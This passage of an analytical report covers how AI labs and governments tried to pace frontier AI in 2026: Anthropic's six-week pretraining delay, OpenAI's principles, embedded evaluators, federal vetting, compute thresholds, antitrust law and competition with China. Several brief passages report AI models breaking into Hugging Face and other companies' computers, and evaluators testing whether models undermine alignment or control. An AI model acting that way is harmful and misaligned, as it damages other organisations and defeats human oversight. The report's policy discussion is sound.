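Anthropic may have revealed more useful information than OpenAI did. A rival can't learn much from another lab's loss values because the units differ, but the AECI scores put both companies' models on one scale. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, three points behind Fable 5.2. The comparison favors Anthropic because it tested Claude in its best internal settings and OpenAI's model in public ones. OpenAI can still estimate that Anthropic has a model about ten points above Astra, while Anthropic has no index score for OpenAI's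 unreleased model. McCandlish's remark about computing may be most useful to companies further behind, which can learn from it that they can reach the frontier with better methods and a training run they can afford.

In Ding's model, this kind of news can make a rival bring forward its next training run. There was no sign of that by early December, but no lab could have planned and finished a large run in the two weeks after Pachocki's post. OpenAI and Anthropic each already knew that the other was close behind, so they may have learned less from the curves than governments and the public, who had seen no comparable figures for either company's internal models.

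## Anthropic delays its next pretraining run

Eight days after OpenAI published its loss curve, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. It said no incident had forced the decision, so the delay is a better test of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses. But the delay probably sets Anthropic's progress back by much less than six weeks, and outsiders have no easy way to verify the delay.

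### The delay and the measures around it

Amodei (2026) announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had reached. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

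Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has given only months, not exact dates. Six weeks before January 1 is November 20, so a delay of exactly six weeks would mean Anthropic had planned to start in the last third of November. If it had planned to start on November 1, the delay would be at least two months.

The delay applies only to the large pretraining run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points to a footnote in which Amodei admits that smaller-scale research continues and will recover "some (but far from all) of the delay". This is a big exception, because labs use most of their research computing for experiments. The run that starts in January will also use a better training recipe than a November run would have.

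Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months. The new group includes several of the company's most senior capabilities leads, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's workforce but a larger share of the teams they are leaving. Losing senior researchers could slow those teams more than delaying one run would.

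Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to improve later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei calls this an experiment, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 days or more. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 69 days after Fable 5.1. If it trains new frontier models at that interval, its capabilities researchers will be without the newest model for about a fifth of the time. With a 90-day wait, they would never use the newest model, because its successor would arrive first.

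Amodei also disclosed two delays to models that Anthropic had already trained. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) conflates these measures with the pretraining delay and describes a six-week pause in releasing the latest model, but the release pause depends on the classifiers and has no fixed length. It must have started recently or exempted some models, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 three weeks before the essay.

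### OpenAI's statement of the same day

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out their two principles:

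- Labs should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and can loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.
- Before a lab crosses each capability threshold, it should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient.

Altman and Brockman would measure progress with perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

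This commits OpenAI to very little. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Their example of restraint is the September pause, which had ended two months earlier. Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter on online learning, called OpenAI's principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since a shared numerical limit would be a real constraint, though none has been set yet.

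OpenAI's position had been somewhat firmer in early September. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling was unilateral. The promise could therefore slow OpenAI down whatever its rivals did, whereas a shared limit slows nobody until the labs agree on it. OpenAI also doesn't want competition to end. Altman and Brockman write that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

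The timing of OpenAI's statement is only weak evidence that it was a reply to Amodei. The statement builds on the proposal Pachocki had published a week earlier, so OpenAI could have prepared it in advance. November 30 was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, as Landymore points out, so the company had its own reason to choose that day.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei justifies Anthropic's existence by arguing that a careful company near the front can make its competitors more careful. Other companies can adopt its safety methods once it publishes them, and its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract researchers its competitors want to hire. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always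 become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei admits that although leading gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the strategy still works from behind, but less powerfully, and says Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He still thinks that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he now believes that the companies must slow down.

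Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate", and because a company can promote good practices from second place. He likes the hiring story but warns that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

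In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm's restraint slows its rivals only if the firm's commitment is convincing. Anthropic's delay is a weak commitment because the company set the new start date itself and will also decide whether its security and alignment have improved enough for the run to begin.

### What the delay costs

The frontier usually advances 1.9 ECI points in six weeks, or 3.8 at twice that pace. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were level in November, so losing even 1.9 points could keep Anthropic out of first place for a while. But Anthropic would lose that much only if all its research stopped.

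Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The median result is that the pretraining delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A waiting period has a larger effect if a lab keeps applying it as AI improves:

| Waiting period for each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
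|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

The second row is based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. His group also expects AI to speed up its own development dramatically. If the speedup is smaller, researchers lose less by going without the newest model.

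Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", and he and Lifland can both be right. Amodei is thinking of a market where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so customers would notice a model that came out a month late. Lifland is asking when AI becomes dangerous, and a late start to one run barely changes that date if researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so investors evidently didn't mind the delay. If the company was still worth about as much as at its IPO, the rise added roughly $200 billion to its value. A one-day rise can have many causes and doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. But a sacrifice is the most convincing evidence of sincerity when an insincere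 company would have refused to make it, and nothing in the share price suggested that this one was expensive. Anthropic also announced the delay eleven days after trading began, too late to reduce what it had raised from the share sale.

The delay also benefits Anthropic directly. A thief who copied the next model's weights would get its capabilities without paying for the research, so better security protects the company's lead as well as the public. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but any company with such valuable secrets would want to do that. The staff transfers are better evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about winning would be reluctant to take senior people off its capabilities teams.

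### Who can check it

Embedded evaluators are the obvious people to verify the delay. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why they need to work inside a lab. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. The behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it. Many dangers also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't judge from the model alone.

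Altman promised on September 12, the day of Amodei's first essay, that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. METR's access at Anthropic is close to that of the company's own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a narrower arrangement at OpenAI.

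| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company equipment and workspace | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, much like the company's own risk team | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Subject | The company's risk assessments | Whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them |
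| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess. OpenAI has agreements with three more assessors: METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's first job is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run, where it sets its own priorities. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

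He welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but says they fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which is useful because readers will at least know where the gaps are.

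The agreements with evaluators are therefore mixed evidence for the "race to the top". OpenAI copied the practice within about two months of the essay, but in a weaker form. Anthropic also may not deserve all the credit. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise and presented its agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

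METR could probably tell whether Anthropic has kept to the delay, because a training run on tens of thousands of chips would be hard to hide from people with that much access. Publishing the evidence might be harder. Anthropic considers information about computing and training commercially sensitive, and had already dropped METR's planned check of how it divides its computing. But METR would need to publish only one sentence confirming that no large pretraining run began before a given date, which would reveal nothing Anthropic hasn't announced itself.

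METR took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic's progress, nearly twice as long as the minimum delay, so a full report would arrive too late for a rival that wanted to wait only as long as Anthropic did. At OpenAI, the work described for Apollo and METR concerns how models behave, not when the company starts a run. If OpenAI announced a similar delay, it would have to expand their work before they could confirm it.

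Confirmation alone wouldn't slow anyone down. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

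### Calls for a much longer slowdown

Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks Amodei asks for far too little. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them.

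Amodei and Lifland disagree about what to do mainly because of China. Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, which a careful country could accept. A delay of many years would use up the whole lead several times over, so Lifland concludes that a domestic slowdown isn't enough and that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that they are serious. If China still refused a deal, he would have them resume as slowly as they could without losing.

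Amodei's numbers partly support this criticism. In September he said one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and two years is at least twice the lead he describes. He could answer that export controls on chips would lengthen the lead, or that the companies can gain time for safety without losing an equal amount of progress, for example by moving staff to safety work. His September plan included coordination with China, but only as the last step. Lifland's plan also has a weakness, since a pause might convince China that it has a chance to catch up instead of persuading it to negotiate.

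### Suspicions of self-interest, and the other labs

Readers of StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong asked whether the delay was real. A commenter named Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its computing on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using such a public promise as cover, an employee would probably expose it. The loss figures Kaplan published four days after the announcement are compatible with Archimedes's suggestion, since Anthropic could keep improving its strongest internal model through RL while the next run is on hold. But they don't show when Anthropic had meant to start that run. An evaluator with access to its earlier plans could settle the question better than any benchmark.

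A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, thinks Anthropic is being rational. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Anthropic would then make the world less safe by stopping alone, although it should still want everyone to slow down together. But every lab can do this calculation with itself as the careful one. If OpenAI's leaders reverse the two numbers, both companies will keep racing because they believe it is the responsible choice.

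A day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap in ability, according to Constantin. It was presenting as an achievement the kind of research that Amodei wanted to slow down. The response that matters from Google, xAI, Meta or the Chinese labs would be a change in when they train their next models, which no outsider could have seen by December 5. Chinese labs may matter less to Anthropic's decision than they once did. RogerDearnaley suspects that American companies have made their models harder to copy through distillation and now worry less about China catching up, which would make a six-week delay easier to accept.

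## What governments have done about the race

A lab that delays its own training doesn't stop the others, so limits on the whole field have to come from governments. In January 2025 American officials treated a Chinese model as a reason to go faster, but from June 2026 they asked to see the strongest American models before release. Congress has still not passed a law on how fast labs may develop AI.

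### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model reasoned at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did, and scored about as well in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model four months earlier. Anyone could download R1's weights. On January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

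DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, but that covered only the final run, and labs use most of their research computing for experiments. Many people mistook the figure for the price of catching up with OpenAI, which contributed to the alarm.

R1 did not cause the deregulation of those weeks. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke Joe Biden's order on AI safety testing, and he did so on the day R1 came out. Three days later he told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The market panic began four days after that.

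R1 mattered more as an argument, because people who already opposed safety rules could now point to a rival close behind. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Officials who thought every month counted should also have kept good chips from China, but they didn't do so consistently. The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, reversed course in July, and said in December that it would allow sales of the stronger H200.

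Altman responded to R1 by promising to "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, but R1 probably didn't change that date, because Altman had said two weeks earlier that the model would arrive in about two weeks. R1 may have changed the dates of other releases.

### Vetting models before release

The government changed direction in 2026:

| Date | Federal action | What had just happened |
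|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive order on testing frontier models | Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview eight weeks earlier |
| June 12 | Order cutting off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic launched both models on June 9 |
| Late June | Request that OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 | The Anthropic models were still offline |
| August | Framework for vetting models | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July |
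| September 29 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Amodei called for pacing, and OpenAI had another incident |

The June 2 order gave agencies 60 days to design classified benchmarks for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to 高. In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework that gives the government and some trusted partners secure access to such a model for up to 30 days before its public release. The order says it doesn't authorize a licensing or approval system.

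Mythos Preview is the most likely cause of the order. Officials had called in bank chiefs on the day Anthropic announced the model, and the order's coverage depends on a model's skill at cyberattack and defense, which Anthropic had warned about. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also called the model the most emblematic evidence of AI's risks. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't explain the August framework or its date, since August 1 is sixty days after June 2 and OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own models until July 20.

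The White House finished its AI framework by the deadline but did not make it public. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, officials went through it privately with more than a dozen companies. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the basic request is for companies to share previews of powerful models before release. More than a month later, the text was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

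Secrecy makes the framework's effect on the race hard to judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched nine major models between September 1 and November 18, so the framework didn't visibly slow them. A full 30-day preview would have taken up more than 40% of the time between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. But a lab can run its own tests during the preview, so the government's review need not delay the release.

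The framework also exempts models whose weights the developer publishes, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This is backwards as safety policy, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It makes more sense as industrial policy. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued that open models increase competition and help defenders, and a review that slowed American open models would have left more of the open-model market to Chinese ones.

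### Releases held at government request

Before the White House finished the framework, Hess (2026) asked in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether it would be truly voluntary. Two episodes in June gave companies reason to doubt that it would be.

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a launch causing official action, since it named the models and came three days after their release. In *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, Stanciuc (2026) called the order a reversal of policy. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this early access did not prevent the order.

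Customers began to regain access on July 1, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had lost 19 days of sales of its best model, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market.

Late that month, OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request. According to 高, officials approved some of them one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the arrangement as "soft compliance", in which a company may volunteer but has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards and its reasons for restricting Anthropic.

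These interventions slowed releases, which almost nothing else on the list did. But a secret test that officials apply to one company at a time also makes going first riskier, and in Ding's terms it gives advanced labs another reason not to warn.

### The Accord and the hotline

Trump and six companies signed the Accord at the White House on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the six companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It counts four layers of oversight, apparently because it separates internal audits from external ones. Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended, and Brockman represented OpenAI (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety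 pact, backs more data centers*).

The Accord has no legal force (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The participants called it "morally binding" and left open whether Congress might later write it into law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Basu summed up its terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

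That summary is fair about speed. Auditors can check whether a lab follows its own safety policy, but the reported commitments don't limit when it trains or releases a model. OpenAI's 11-day pause was probably still in force on the day of the signing, but the commitments wouldn't have required it. OpenAI cited the Accord when it brought in embedded evaluators, but Altman had promised them 17 days before the signing, so the Accord didn't prompt the promise, though it may have helped him keep it.

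The same month, while Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei praised this in his November essay. The visit explains the timing better than any model launch does. But AI agents had broken into other companies' computers that summer, which may have helped put the subject on the agenda.

A hotline is useful if one country's AI system launches an attack that the other government might mistake for a deliberate one. It does little to help the two countries pace AI development. In the models of mutual restraint, each side must be able to detect when the other starts racing, but each side reports only what it chooses to over a hotline, and an incident report doesn't show when a Chinese or American lab begins its next training run.

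### Counting operations

State laws have gone further than federal policy, and whether they cover a model depends on how many arithmetic operations are used to train it. A company can calculate this number before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after pretraining. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold but requires developers to report most incidents within 72 hours. Neither law limits how fast a company develops AI.

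On December 4, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that the threshold had missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He said that relying on the threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some Claude models may still have exceeded the threshold, and one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, but the duties for each release or incident depend on the model involved. 机器之心 reports that McCandlish was referring to single training runs, so a model trained in several stages could still exceed the threshold in California, which counts compute cumulatively.

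When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. The rough estimates below show what the change would do. The first applies the standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token to DeepSeek's published numbers (37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens). The others are derived from Epoch AI's speculative estimates.

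| Model | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 9 × 10²⁴ | No | Just below |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | over 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The lower threshold would cover GPT-5 but not the model that alarmed policymakers in Washington in 2025. It would also become outdated quickly. If training efficiency triples each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. If efficiency grows ninefold each year, that reduction will take about one year.

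The investor David Sacks, whom Trump made his AI adviser in 2025, objected to the compute threshold when an Anthropic-written bill circulated in Congress in October. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Training costs partly support his claim. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A revenue test like California's would address most of his objection.

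McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than its peers. If he is right, Anthropic is asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models, although the claim also makes the company look good. He sensibly concludes that laws should take into account what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of a training run. OpenAI has proposed another option, limits on pretraining loss, but a lab can deliberately make its loss look worse.

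### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI can each slow down alone, but agreeing with each other to do it is legally dangerous. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output without weighing their benefits. A pact to delay launches or stop at a certain capability could look a lot like a restriction on output. Executives who make such deals risk up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

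Safety is a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Informal support from officials doesn't help much either. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Court said that a scheme did not gain immunity because government employees knew of it and tacitly approved. Six companies that used the Accord as cover for a joint training pause would therefore be taking a real legal risk.

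The danger varies a lot with the kind of coordination:

| What the labs do together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Ask Congress for a law that binds them all | Very low, because the courts protect joint lobbying |
| Share test methods or warnings about security flaws | Low |
| Write common safety standards | Moderate, and higher if the standards shut out smaller rivals |
| Exchange launch dates, training plans or computing budgets | High |
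| Agree to delay training or cap capabilities | Highest |

Only the last two rows matter for pacing. A lab that paces only until it sees a rival racing has to know the rival's plans, and competitors should be most careful about exchanging those. A lab can still match a rival's public announcement on its own initiative, as Anthropic did when it published its loss curve.

Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). That effort became more significant in September, when Amodei asked for coordination between labs. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

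Their suspicion has a precedent in 1969, when the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. Companies that agree to go slowly may harm the public. AI labs with an exemption could delay cheaper models, or set standards that only they can afford to meet. But existing law does hinder labs from telling each other "we will stop if you stop", the one promise that would solve their collective-action problem. A narrow exemption could cover only safety thresholds, require officials to attend the talks and expire after a year or two. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a similar protection for some voluntary agreements that the government supervises.

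### Amodei's five principles

A law that made every lab wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because the labs would be obeying a statute and would need no agreement with one another. In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for such a law. Parekh gives a fuller account of them:

1. Labs assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
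2. Government agencies, or testers they license, check models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
3. Embedded evaluators work in every lab, much as examiners do in banks.
4. Labs wait 60 to 90 days, by Parekh's account, before using a new model to improve the next one.
5. A qualified agency stops models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

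Amodei had asked for much less in June, when he wanted mandatory tests above a compute threshold and a power to block or reverse releases, modeled on the agency that certifies aircraft. He thought stricter rules might become necessary but said "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Five months later he wanted the government to be able to stop training as well as releases, which Parekh describes as close to a license to train. The change is good evidence that the summer's incidents and the faster pace of research affected what Anthropic asks for.

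In September he had also considered limiting speed by capping the computing that labs use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds, because a lab can get past one by making its model safer. This also suits his company, which says it needs less computing than its rivals and was affected by an unexplained government order in June. He asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

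Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. OpenAI wants a single national standard to replace state rules. Google proposes that an independent body, supported by the industry and overseen by the government, verify voluntary audits. 高 reports that the three leading labs disagreed about who should make the rules, though all spoke of the need for safety.

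Congress may take up some of this in 2027. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Trump would still have to sign it, and his administration has spent a year trying to curb state AI laws.

### The argument from China

The best argument against all these rules is that they could let China take a lasting lead in AI, and it applies even if the risks are large. If AI soon does most of the work of AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and whichever country has it then might stay ahead for good. An American law can't slow Chinese labs, and no treaty yet lets American officials check whether they have slowed down. If a Chinese lab took the lead during an American pause, a one-party state would get the strongest tools for surveillance, hacking and war. The lab's models would also follow whatever safety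 rules China chose, so the pause might not make AI safer. R1 strengthens this argument, since DeepSeek matched a new American method within months.

Amodei accepts much of this argument. In Mowshowitz's summary, he replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He supports three bills on chip exports and security for that purpose.

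Whether he is right depends on how long the lead is:

| Basis of the estimate | American lead |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's average since 2023 | 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| Amodei in November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Best American and Chinese ECI scores in mid-2026 (161.3 and 153.2), at 16.6 points a year | About 6 months |

These figures compare public models, but American labs seem to have internal models two to three months ahead of the ones they sell. Their real lead may therefore be longer, unless Chinese labs hold their models back for as long.

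Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would shorten the United States' lead over China by about two months by the time AI research is fully automated. A lead of six or seven months would shrink to four or five. If the lead is only four months, Epoch AI's lowest figure, it would shrink to two, which is uncomfortable but still a lead. The loss could be smaller, because Chinese labs learn from American ones and have less to copy when American labs slow down. DeepSeek, for example, built R1 after OpenAI had shown that long reasoning worked.

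The reply gets weaker each time someone uses it to justify a delay. A two-month delay shortens the lead by two months, and the next delay starts from what remains, unless export controls or better research have lengthened the lead again. Acceleration also raises the stakes, because each month of lead is worth more when progress is faster.

Competition with China is a strong argument against the United States alone slowing down for several years, but a much weaker one against a single two-month delay for every American lab. Officials who reject even the short delay would have to explain why two months is too much to give up when the same administration was willing to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.
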